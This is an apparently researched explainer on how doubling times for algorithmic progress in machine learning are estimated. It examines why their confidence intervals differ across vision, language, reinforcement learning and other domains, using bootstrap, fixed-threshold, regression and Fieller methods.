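# Statistical uncertainty in estimates of algorithmic progress, and whether AI domains differ

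## What a doubling time measures and what its interval means

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a given level of performance. It comes from better network designs, better training methods and more carefully prepared data. Researchers measure this computation as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a training run performs. They usually measure the speed of progress as a doubling time, the number of months it takes better algorithms alone to halve the compute needed for a fixed result. The name refers to efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed halves.

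*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates a doubling time of about 9 months for image classification, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. For language models, the March 2024 preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The NeurIPS conference version kept the 8 months in its abstract but gave a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. The central estimates for vision and language are a month apart, while the intervals are roughly 9 to 21 months wide. Whether these estimates can show that AI domains improve at different speeds depends on what the intervals cover and what they leave out.

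### Effective compute

Scores on different tasks are hard to compare because they come in different units. Even on one task, equal gains in score are not equally hard to achieve. A rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by holding the score fixed and counting the operations needed to reach it. Operations are the same unit in every domain, which makes it possible to compare vision and language.

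Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some reference year. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed result 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute, which they interpreted as how much someone would have had to scale up the models of 2012, with more parameters and data but no new ideas, to match those of 2018.

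*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, an undated essay, points out that a measure of progress can depend on the benchmark, the metric and the level of performance. It can also depend on the direction of the comparison, which may be how much extra compute 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 performance, or how much compute 2024 algorithms save in matching 2020 performance. The two answers are equal only if a better algorithm saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, depicts this case as a curve of capability against compute that shifts to the left without changing its slope, but calls the picture oversimplified. A doubling time given without a scale assumes this parallel shift. It also usually includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms, which is why Epoch AI prefers the name "software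 progress".

### Converting between units

The growth rate is the number of doublings per year, which is 12 divided by the doubling time in months. Raising 2 to the power of the growth rate gives the factor by which the compute needed for the same result falls each year. A doubling time of 8 months means 12/8 = 1.5 doublings per year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. A result that takes 1,000 units of compute at the start takes about 350 after one year and 125 after two.

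| Doubling time (months) | Doublings a year | Times less compute each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 64 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| 14 | 0.86 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 22 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 1.4 |

The literature also uses other notations, which can make one estimate look like several. The 9-month doubling time for vision appears as 0.4 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year in Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, and as 0.92 a year in natural logarithms in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

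A doubling time is the reciprocal of a growth rate, so the same difference in months represents a smaller difference in rate when progress is slow. The range from 14 to 25 months is more than twice as wide as the range from 4 to 9 months, yet it covers a difference of only 0.38 doublings a year, compared with 1.67. At zero progress the doubling time is infinite. Growth rates are easier to work with because zero progress is a rate of zero, and one can subtract the rate in one domain from the rate in another.

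### The share owed to algorithms

The algorithmic share is a separate quantity, the fraction of total progress that comes from algorithms rather than from more compute or data. It is hard to determine because the causes interact. Suppose an old image classifier scores 60% and a new one scores 80%. The old algorithms with the new compute would score 70%, and the new algorithms with the old compute would score 64%. If we add the compute first, we attribute 10 points to compute and the remaining 10 to algorithms. If we add the algorithms first, we attribute 4 points to algorithms and 16 to compute.

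The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is each cause's contribution averaged over all the orders in which the causes can be added. Here algorithms get 7 of the 20 points (35%) and compute gets 13 (65%). Erdil and Besiroglu do the same with three causes (algorithms, compute and data), which can be added in six orders. In practice nobody trains the hybrid systems that the calculation requires. Their scores come from a fitted equation, so any error in the equation affects the shares.

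The share of progress due to algorithms also depends on how fast training compute grows, so it doesn't measure how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms double effective compute every 8 months and laboratories double their training compute every 6 months, algorithms supply 1.5 of the 3.5 doublings a year, or 43% of progress on a logarithmic scale. If laboratories slow to one doubling every 12 months, the algorithmic share rises to 60%, even though algorithms improve at the same rate as before.

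### How a bootstrap makes an interval

Take five invented models that all reach the same score.

| Model | Year | Compute (units) | As a power of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,024 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 128 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 512 | 9 |
| D | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 16 | 4 |

A least-squares line through the powers of 2 falls by 1.5 a year, which means 1.5 halvings a year, or a doubling time of 8 months. With only five models, a slightly different set might have given another answer. The bootstrap estimates how much the answer might vary, using only the data at hand. We draw five models from the table at random, putting each back before the next draw, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. Then we fit the line again. The draw A, C, C, D, D gives 2 halvings a year, or a doubling time of 6 months, while B, B, C, C, E gives 1 halving a year, or 12 months. After several thousand draws,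 we sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval.

Some draws are useless. For example, the draw B, B, B, C, C gives a rising line, as if algorithms had been getting worse, so its doubling time is minus 6 months. With a small or noisy dataset, such draws are common enough to push one end of the interval towards infinity.

For a plain trend line, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a simpler method, converting the two ends of the regression slope's ordinary confidence interval into doubling times. For the five toy models, the 90% interval of the slope is 0.26 to 2.7 halvings a year, which gives 4.4 to 46 months; the 95% interval includes zero. The same method gives a doubling time of 5.3 months for the training compute of frontier models, with an interval of only 5.1 to 5.5 months. This interval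 is so narrow partly because the regression only fits one recorded quantity over time. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually have to separate the effect of the year from the effect of compute, which also rose over time.

A 95% interval is computed by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, provided that the equation is right and the models are something like a random sample. This does not mean that the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside a particular interval. A 90% interval from the same draws is narrower, since it cuts off 5% at each end instead of 2.5%. The published language interval is nevertheless wider than the one in the preprint, even though its confidence level is lower.

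### Sampling, measurement and specification

Sampling uncertainty comes from having few models, and the bootstrap is designed to measure it. The vision study uses about a hundred models and the language study roughly 230. More models would help, but each needs a known training compute, a date, and a score on a benchmark that stayed in use. Epoch AI names the scarcity of such data as the main reason the error bars in this field are so wide.

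Measurement uncertainty comes from wrong figures in the table. Most of the papers behind the vision estimate do not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu reconstruct it. They either count operations from the architecture and the amount of training, or multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed used, which they often assume is 30%. If model E in the toy table really took 64 units instead of 16, the slope would drop to 1.1 halvings a year and the doubling time would become 10.9 months. The bootstrap cannot detect this error, because every draw that includes E includes the wrong number. Random errors widen the interval by adding scatter, but errors in one direction that grow in later years change the slope without changing the interval's width.

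Specification uncertainty comes from the choice of equation. The toy line assumes that compute needs fall by the same factor every year. But a single invention between years 2 and 3 that cut the compute needed about 25-fold, with no other progress, could also explain the data. This step fits the five points more closely than the line does (the squared errors sum to 4.7, against 8.3), though it has the advantage that its date can be chosen freely. For year 5, the line predicts a further 2.8-fold reduction, while the step predicts none. Refitting the line to resampled data can't capture this uncertainty, because every refit assumes a constant rate. The same problem applies to the real estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a constant pace in their main equation, and warn that their data are too limited to show whether the pace was constant.

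A bootstrap of one equation captures mainly sampling uncertainty. The vision interval of 4 to 25 months and the language preprint's interval of 5 to 14 months each come from one equation. Ho and colleagues got the interval of 2 to 22 months in the published language abstract by pooling the results of many equations, so it also includes a good deal of specification error. It is therefore not directly comparable with the vision interval.

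### Rates that travel between domains

Differences between domains matter in practice because forecasters repeatedly apply a rate measured in one domain to another. The estimate of 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute already did this. Its 25-fold saving came from image classification, while the largest training runs were for systems that played games and processed language. Hernandez and Brown knew this, and thought 25 was more likely too low than too high, partly because they had seen faster gains in translation and games.

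Epoch AI's forecasting tool is the most explicit about applying a rate from one domain to AI in general. It takes the rate for vision, with an 80% interval equivalent to a doubling time of about 5 to 15 months, and applies a "domain transfer multiplier" to allow for a different pace of progress towards transformative AI. Other papers use no such multiplier. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses a 16-month doubling time from image classifiers to draw one of its curves for AI scaling in general. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies gains from hardware, investment and algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows about 10 times a year, and advises readers to look up current estimates because each factor is so uncertain.

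This borrowing is sensible if domains share one underlying rate, and pooling vision with language then gives a better estimate than either alone. If the rates differ, a borrowed rate is biased, and more vision data will not remove the bias.

The width of the interval matters even when the rate is applied within its own domain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the language rate, rounded to 3 times a year, to a model that needs 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022, and concludes that about 1,000 would be enough in 2024. With doubling times at the ends of the preprint's interval, 14 and 5 months, the model would need about 3,000 chips or about 360. At the ends of the published interval, 22 and 2 months, it would need about 4,700 chips or two or three. The figure of two or three chips is not credible, and Ho and colleagues advise scepticism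 about the fast end of their range. But the difference between 360 and 4,700 chips still matters to a regulator deciding how small a cluster to watch.

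## Estimates from a fixed score: re-trained image models and reinforcement-learning curves

A fixed-threshold estimate starts from a score that some early model reached. For each later model, researchers find the training compute at which it first matched that score, usually well before the end of its training. They then fit a trend line through the models that needed less compute than any before them. The method avoids one source of error because it doesn't use an equation linking performance to compute and data. However, it requires each model's learning curve, a record of its score during training, which not every paper publishes.

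### Sixteen image classifiers

Few learning curves were available, so Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, re-trained old models. They tested the models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about 1.28 million training images. Their threshold was the 79.1% score of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the present wave of interest in neural networks. The score is the share of test images for which the network's first five guesses include the right label. Hernandez and Brown trained 15 networks from open-source code, mostly with the suggested settings, and got the figures for a sixteenth, EfficientNet-b0, from its developers.

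The compute for each model is the number of passes through the training images, times the number of images, times the operations per image. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. Multiplying by three, the usual allowance for the extra work of training, gives 266 × 10^15 operations. EfficientNet-b0 took 4 passes at 0.39 billion, or 6 × 10^15 operations, which is 44 times less. (The paper labels these totals "teraflop/s-days", but the arithmetic only works in units of 10^15 operations. This doesn't affect the ratios.) Hernandez and Brown report a doubling time of 16 months, based on the 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019.

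Only six of the sixteen models ever held the record for least compute:

| Model | Year | Passes through the images | Operations per image (billions) | Compute (10^15 operations) | Saving against AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 21 |
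| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6 | 44 |

The other ten do not affect the slope, though some were important advances by other measures. ResNet-50, a 2015 network far more accurate than AlexNet, needed 119 units to reach AlexNet's score, about twice as many as GoogLeNet a year earlier. VGG-11 needed 368, more than AlexNet itself, though its final accuracy was higher than AlexNet's.

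Hernandez and Brown give no interval for the 16-month estimate or any other rate in their paper, but the six record-setting models are enough to calculate a rough one. A least-squares line through them, dated by year, also gives 16 months, with a standard 95% interval of about 13 to 22 months. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 15 to 18 months, and omitting AlexNet changes the estimate most. The 95% interval is probably too narrow because it treats the six models as independent measurements. A record can only fall, which keeps the points closer to a falling line than independent measurements would be.

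It also leaves out choices that affect the measurements. AlexNet's 90 passes are just the length of its full training run, and it had already reached 78.8% after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, and the fitted doubling time would be about 18 months.

A second choice concerns the learning rate, which sets how much a network adjusts at each training step. The standard schedule cut it tenfold after 30 passes, and many models reached AlexNet's score on the very next pass. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every model they trained except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold, equal to 16 to 32 months of progress at the overall trend, but hardly changed the models' final accuracy.

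The 44-fold estimate may also be too low. The re-implemented AlexNet probably started from better initial values than the original. The later networks used settings chosen for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's score quickly. More importantly, the measurement begins only once a model has reached that score, so it excludes the ideas that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that new capabilities of this kind might represent an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more, though they don't try to measure it.

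### Rates drawn from two systems

For other tasks they had only pairs of systems to compare:

| Task | Earlier system | Later system | Saving | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
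| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, trained afresh | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

The first row compares Seq2Seq, a translation network from 2014, with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most later language models. Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10^19 operations to train. Fully training the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18, and its developers reported that it matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. At that point it had used about 6.6 × 10^17 operations, roughly 61 times fewer than Seq2Seq.

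These rates look much faster than the 16 months for vision, but nobody can compute a sampling error for them. A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so there is no scatter from which to estimate the error. The bootstrap fails too, because two of the four possible draws from two systems pick the same system twice and give no line, while the other two give the original line. The resulting interval would have zero width however imprecise the estimate was.

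The choice of pair also affects the estimate. The Transformer was a natural choice because it was a large advance, but ending the measurement at a large advance makes progress look fast. If nobody had improved on the Transformer for another three years, a measurement over the full six years would have found the same 61-fold saving and a doubling time of 12 months.

Dates matter just as much over short periods. The paper puts the second Dota 2 training run two months after the first system beat the world champions, but OpenAI's post announcing the study gives three months. Using three months instead of two changes the doubling time from 25 days to 39. Part of the 5-fold saving also comes from changes to the game, which occurred about every two weeks during the first system's ten months of training. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota 2 rates come mostly from single research groups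 over short periods and shouldn't be read like the rates for vision and translation.

Measuring more systems on the same tasks would extend the pairs into series. In 2020, OpenAI announced that it would publicly track efficiency records in vision and translation, and it invited submissions. As of January 2025, an index listed the last update to its repository, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), as June 2020.

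### Counting samples in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting in an environment, such as a video game, and receiving rewards. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) also used a fixed threshold, but counted samples instead of operations. A sample is one step of interaction with the environment, such as one frame of the game. An algorithm that reaches the same score with half the samples is twice as sample-efficient.

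He read the sample counts off learning curves in published papers rather than training anything himself. The curves covered 57 Atari games taken together and simulated bodies learning movements such as walking or running. Some bodies received exact positions and speeds as input ("state-based" control), while others received only images ("pixel-based" control). For each task and score, he took the record as of each publication date, whether or not that publication improved on it, and fitted an exponential curve. Long periods without progress therefore lengthen the doubling time.

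He reports doubling times of around 10 to 18 months for Atari, 5 to 24 months for state-based control and 4 to 9 months for pixel-based control. A selection of the underlying estimates, in months, shows where the ranges come from:

| Task | At a lower score | At a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (state-based) | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| Ant (state-based) | 16.4 | 11.6 |
| Walker2D (state-based) | 14.6 | 10.9 |
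| HalfCheetah (state-based) | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Humanoid (state-based) | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Cheetah Run (pixel-based) | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Atari, median of 57 games | 10.8 | 17.8 |

Each range runs from the smallest to the largest point estimate in its group, so it is not a confidence interval. The groups contain 4 combinations of task and score for Atari, 10 for state-based control and 12 for pixel-based control. Each point estimate also has its own sampling error, which Dorner does not estimate. Adding tasks can only widen a range or leave it unchanged, whereas adding data usually narrows a confidence interval.

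The spread could reflect real differences between tasks, noise, or both. Most combinations have only a little over ten publications. The estimates also aren't independent, because many of the same algorithms recur from task to task. Still, Ho and colleagues include his work among the earlier studies when they write that their language estimate falls within the range of those studies' confidence intervals.

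For one Atari estimate, the fitting method matters far more than the threshold. The table's figure of 17.8 months is for matching C51, a 2017 algorithm. Fitting only the publications that set a record lowers it to 1.2 months, while treating the record as continuous in time raises it to 25.6 or 42.6 months, depending on when the data end. The results differ this much because the record changed only once in three years. Dorner finds that the method usually makes less difference than the choice of task and score, but the 17.8-month estimate is the upper end of his Atari range.

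Sample use also differs from training compute, because an algorithm can learn several times from the same sample, and each repetition adds operations. Dorner cites work in which tuning an existing Atari algorithm for scarce data made it more than 10 times as sample-efficient, and a case in which compute per sample rose 32-fold. A system that used a tenth of the samples and 32 times the compute on each would need 3.2 times as much compute in total, so it would be more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient. He thinks most of the improvements he studied added much less compute than that, and notes that the main Atari algorithms all used networks of the same size. The doubling time for sample efficiency may therefore be a fair guide to compute efficiency on Atari, but he did not measure compute efficiency.

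A change in researchers' goals could also look like algorithmic progress. Early researchers had little reason to limit the number of samples they used, because simulators generate them easily. The most ambitious projects went from using 200 million samples per Atari game in 2015 to 90 billion. Later researchers increasingly tried to use fewer, particularly in pixel-based control, where many recent papers explicitly aimed at sample efficiency. Pixel-based control also has the fastest doubling times and the shortest history, since its benchmark dates only from 2018. If the trend on one of its tasks continued, a simulated body would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years. Dorner thinks this is most likely impossible and expects the exponential trend to break down soon.

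### How far the threshold moves the result

Hernandez and Brown worried that their rate might depend heavily on the score they had chosen. They repeated the comparison at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, found a 10-fold saving over four years, and gave the doubling time as 17 months, surprisingly close to 16. (Ten-fold over exactly four years is a doubling every 14 months, which is still close.)

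Erdil and Besiroglu came to a different conclusion. They estimated how fast the compute requirement halves at five levels of ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only the first guess:

| Accuracy required | Halving time (months) | Halvings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 1.8 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 2.2 |
| 88% | 0.67 | 17.9 |

The halving time varies more than tenfold, with nearly all of the variation in the last row. It falls by less than a third between 60% and 84%, then by a factor of eight between 84% and 88%. The small change between 60% and 84% fits reasonably well with the small difference Hernandez and Brown found between two modest scores.

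Erdil and Besiroglu explain the pattern by noting that an older network can reach an easy score if given enough compute, which limits the saving from a newer one. To reach a score near the current best, the older network may need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so the saving has no clear upper limit. There is also very little data near 88%, because few models score that high and those that do are recent. Erdil and Besiroglu give no intervals for the five figures and do not describe how they computed them. The 0.67-month figure is more useful as a warning about the method than as an estimate, since it would mean that compute needs fall roughly 250,000-fold a year.

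They also use the threshold to explain why the 16-month halving time is longer than the 9 months from their own regression. Their table gives this explanation little support. AlexNet's first guess is right about 63% of the time, and at a 60% threshold the table lists a halving time of 7.7 months, about half the figure from the re-trained models. (Elsewhere they give AlexNet's accuracy as 36.7%, which seems to be its error rate.) Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, such as the choice of models or the way of computing the rate. They themselves suggest that re-trained versions of old models may benefit from modern software without anyone noticing.

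A harder threshold does not always mean faster progress. The higher score has the shorter doubling time in all five of Dorner's state-based tasks, as the explanation predicts, but it has the longer one for Atari and Cheetah Run. So no simple correction would make estimates at different thresholds comparable.

Language models raise a similar difficulty. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute over ten years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares this with a saving of perhaps only 20-fold for models trained with 10^16 operations.

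This weakens any comparison of domains based on fixed scores. Nobody knows which score on a walking task is as hard to reach as 79.1% on ImageNet, so a gap between two domains might partly reflect how hard the chosen scores are to reach. In Dorner's data, changing the chosen score on a single task, Hopper, changes the doubling time from 24 months to 8. That is a difference of one doubling a year, compared with 1.25 doublings a year between vision (a doubling time of 16 months) and translation (6 months).

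### Speech, proteins and image generation

We know of no estimate of this kind with a usable interval outside vision, language and games. Researchers in other domains record progress, but mostly in units that can't be converted into a doubling time for training compute.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), for example, tracked speech recognition by its error rates, and found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy across several kinds of machine learning. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) uses the word error rate, the standard measure of mistakes in a transcript. This rate had stopped improving on the two most studied benchmarks. It was better there than the human figures, although people still understood speech better than machines in most settings. An old error rate could still serve as a threshold, but someone would have to re-train a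 series of speech recognisers and count the operations each one needed to reach it, as Hernandez and Brown did for images.

Grace also reports that some solvers for optimisation problems roughly doubled in speed each year and that chess programs gained around 50 rating points a year. These figures measure the performance of finished programs, not the compute needed to train them.

Protein models, which learn from amino-acid sequences much as language models learn from text, come closer to allowing a fixed-score estimate. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) puts the training compute of one such model, ESM2-150M, at about 10^21 operations, against 6 × 10^21 for ProtBERT. These are totals for whole training runs, so the sixfold difference does not measure the reduction in compute needed to reach a fixed score. That would require knowing how much compute each model had used when it reached the same score.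 The ESM2-150M total is also a reconstruction, because the model's developers did not report one.

*Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) found that a single pass through the data, stopped once the model no longer improved, gave results competitive with larger models trained on far more compute. This is one comparison of training methods, so it doesn't give a rate of progress over time. The paper also concluded that the scaling laws of language models, which relate performance to compute and data, do not apply to proteins, so using them to estimate that rate would be risky.

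For image generation, no estimate has come to light at all.

The domains with estimates are probably not typical. Grace warned that people tend to notice and report problems where progress is fast, and that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others. Hernandez and Brown looked only at tasks with heavy investment and widely recognised progress, and Dorner chose his by popularity, which he suspects goes together with sustained progress. If neglected domains improve more slowly, these studies would not show it.

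Newer work applies the fixed-score method mostly to language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models into bands of estimated capability and looks for later models that match earlier ones with less training compute, as a check on its main estimate. One fixed-score estimate does have an interval, but it is for the price of running models rather than the compute needed to train them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 3.2-fold yearly fall in the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The 90% interval is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year, so the price halves every 7 months, with a range of about 4 to 19. This estimate also comes from only a few openly available models over a short period.

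## Regression on published image classifiers

Re-training old networks takes time and computing power, and it requires usable code. Erdil and Besiroglu instead used results that developers had already published. They fitted an equation that predicts a classifier's accuracy from its training compute, number of training images and year of publication. The year term captures improvement that compute and data don't explain, and comparing it with the compute term gives a doubling time. This kind of equation is an augmented scaling law, and Ho and colleagues later applied the same approach to language models.

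To separate the effect of compute from the effect of time, the regression needs models from the same year trained with different amounts of compute, and models from different years trained with similar amounts. Training compute rose over the period, so the hundred or so models provide fewer of these comparisons than they would if compute and year were unrelated.

### The data and the equation

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, examined 1,058 papers on five tasks to study how performance depends on computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the ImageNet part of this collection. They report a dataset of 124 models, though a summary of the work, *revisiting algorithmic progress*, mentions a hundred. They took at most three of the best models from each paper. They left out re-implementations of older models, whose reported accuracy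 they found unreliable, and networks designed by automated search, which probably respond differently to added compute.

The equation multiplies two terms, one for compute and one for data:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

P is the share of test images for which the network's top prediction is correct. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Compute and data are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, which the paper gives as 4.7 × 10^17 operations and 1.28 million images, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The model adds random error to the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), so predicted accuracy stays between 0% and 100%.

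| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | Standard error | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | Compute term for AlexNet in 2012 | 0.889 | 0.313 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| α_year | Yearly improvement in the use of compute | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α_compute | Effect of more compute | 0.154 | 0.045 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β₁ | Data term for AlexNet in 2012 | 1.783 | 0.285 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
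| β_year | Yearly improvement in the use of data | 0.019 | 0.034 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| β_data | Effect of more data | 0.063 | 0.014 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

For AlexNet, σ(0.889) is 0.71 and σ(1.783) is 0.86, so the predicted accuracy is 61%, close to the actual figure of about 63%. Doubling AlexNet's compute adds 1.8 percentage points, and doubling its images adds 0.4. One year of better algorithms, with the same compute and data, adds 2.9. The typical prediction error at this level of accuracy is about 2.8 points, roughly equal to one year of algorithmic progress.

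Because the terms multiply, a shortage of data limits what compute can achieve. With AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012, unlimited compute would raise σ(C) to 1 but accuracy to only 86%. The interval for β_year includes zero, so the regression finds no clear improvement in how well algorithms use data. One reason, as one of the two authors told readers of *revisiting algorithmic progress*, is that more than half the models used exactly the same training set. Others trained first on a larger collection and then on ImageNet. Adding a term for how well such training transfers did not improve the model.

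The equation also treats algorithms and compute as substitutes, so a later year can always make up for less compute at a fixed rate. The same author said they had assumed this rather than inferred it from the data. He expects some dependence between the two, but thinks it would show only in extreme combinations that developers rarely train, such as a very modern algorithm with very little compute. The equation also lets accuracy reach 100% with unlimited compute and data, although 1–2% of ImageNet's labels are probably wrong. He thought this mattered little for describing the past decade, but did not trust the model far outside its data.

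Unmeasured differences in algorithm quality may also bias the estimates. If developers with better methods also choose larger training runs, the compute coefficient includes some of the effect of those methods. Whitfill (2025) raises this problem for the language regression in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*.

### From two coefficients to a doubling time

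Halving the compute of a model lowers C by α_compute × ln 2, which is 0.154 × 0.693 = 0.107. Each year of better algorithms raises C by 0.159. Algorithms therefore make up for the lost compute in 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months. In general:

doubling time in years = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year

The intercepts and data coefficients drop out. So does the reference to AlexNet, because measuring compute in different units changes only α₁.

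Erdil and Besiroglu report a doubling time of 8.95 months instead of 8.06 because they take the mean of the doubling times from their bootstrap draws. A few very slow draws raise a mean more than equally extreme fast draws lower it. For example, 4 and 16 months are each a factor of two from 8, but their mean is 10. The 95% interval from the same calculation is 3.55 to 25.40 months.

The paper also reports the inverse ratio, α_year/α_compute, as yearly growth in effective compute of 100.96%, with a 95% interval of 24.60% to 215.18%. The percentage is misleading because the ratio is a rate in natural logarithms. A value of 1.01 means that effective compute grows each year by a factor of e^1.01, or 2.7, rather than the factor of 2 that the percentage implies. The interval corresponds to doubling times of 3.9 to 33.8 months.

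The two intervals should agree, since inverting each draw's ratio leaves the same draws at the extremes. They probably come from separate bootstrap runs. The paper describes runs of 100 draws, so a 95% interval cuts off only two or three draws at each end, and its limits can easily shift between runs. The eight-month difference at the slow end is large enough to matter. Several thousand draws would have largely removed it, though they would not make up for the small number of models.

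### Why the slow end stretches

The year coefficient is the denominator of the doubling time, and it is small and uncertain. Lowering it in equal steps, with the compute coefficient fixed at 0.154, raises the doubling time in larger and larger steps:

| Year coefficient | Doubling time (months) | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.212 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.159 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.106 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.053 | 24.2 | 0.5 |
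| 0 | Infinite | 0 |

The doubling time lengthens to about 46 months at 0.028, the lower limit of the published interval, but shortens only to 6 months at the upper limit, 0.212. Thompson and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the parent dataset. They estimated how error rates fall with compute, then inverted the slope to find how compute must grow as performance improves. Compute grew as about the 9th power of performance, with a 95% interval from the 7th power to the 13.9th, even though the interval for the slope was symmetric.

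For the same reason, the choice of confidence level affects the slow end of the interval more than the fast end. Moving from the 80% interval that Epoch AI uses to the paper's 95% interval lowers the fast end by about a month and raises the slow end by more than ten months.

The published upper limit of 25.4 months is well below 46 months because the bootstrap re-estimates both coefficients together in each draw. The 46-month figure combines an unusually low year coefficient with a typical compute coefficient. A year coefficient of 0.028 gives 25.4 months only if the compute coefficient is about 0.086, near the bottom of its range, so both coefficients were probably low in at least some of the slowest draws. This could happen when the data term accounts for more of the improvement and leaves less for the compute term. Erdil and Besiroglu do not publish the paired values needed to check this.

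This pattern is not guaranteed. In many regressions where two inputs rise together, draws with a lower coefficient for one have a higher coefficient for the other. That would pair low year coefficients with high compute coefficients and extend the slow end of the range even further.

The bootstrap's joint interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months is narrower than the interval from varying the year coefficient alone, but it is wider when both are converted to doublings per year (0.47 to 3.4, compared with 0.26 to 2.0). It is wider in those units because it includes the uncertainty in the compute coefficient, which mostly affects the fast end. With the year coefficient at 0.159 and the compute coefficient at its lower limit of 0.075, the doubling time falls to 3.9 months.

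Later estimates that divide by an uncertain compute slope also have poorly constrained upper bounds. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates progress from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Its estimate is 1.265 a year in natural logarithms, with a 95% interval of 0.667 to 3.614. The upper bound is about four times as far from the estimate as the lower bound. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a range of 3-fold to 40-fold a year and attributes much of that width to uncertainty in its compute slope.

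### Fieller's intervals

Fieller's method builds a confidence interval for a ratio without dividing one uncertain number by another. As Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios*, it tests whether the data are consistent with each candidate value of the ratio. If the true doubling time is T years, then ln 2 × α_compute − T × α_year should be zero, apart from estimation error. The 95% confidence interval consists of every T for which this difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

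For the 16 months from the re-trained networks, T is 1.33 years and the difference is 0.107 − 0.212 = −0.105. If the errors in the two coefficients are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is 0.068. The difference is then 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the interval includes 16 months. For 24 months, the difference is 2.2 standard errors from zero, so that value is outside the interval. Testing every value this way gives an interval of 3.1 to 20.1 months.

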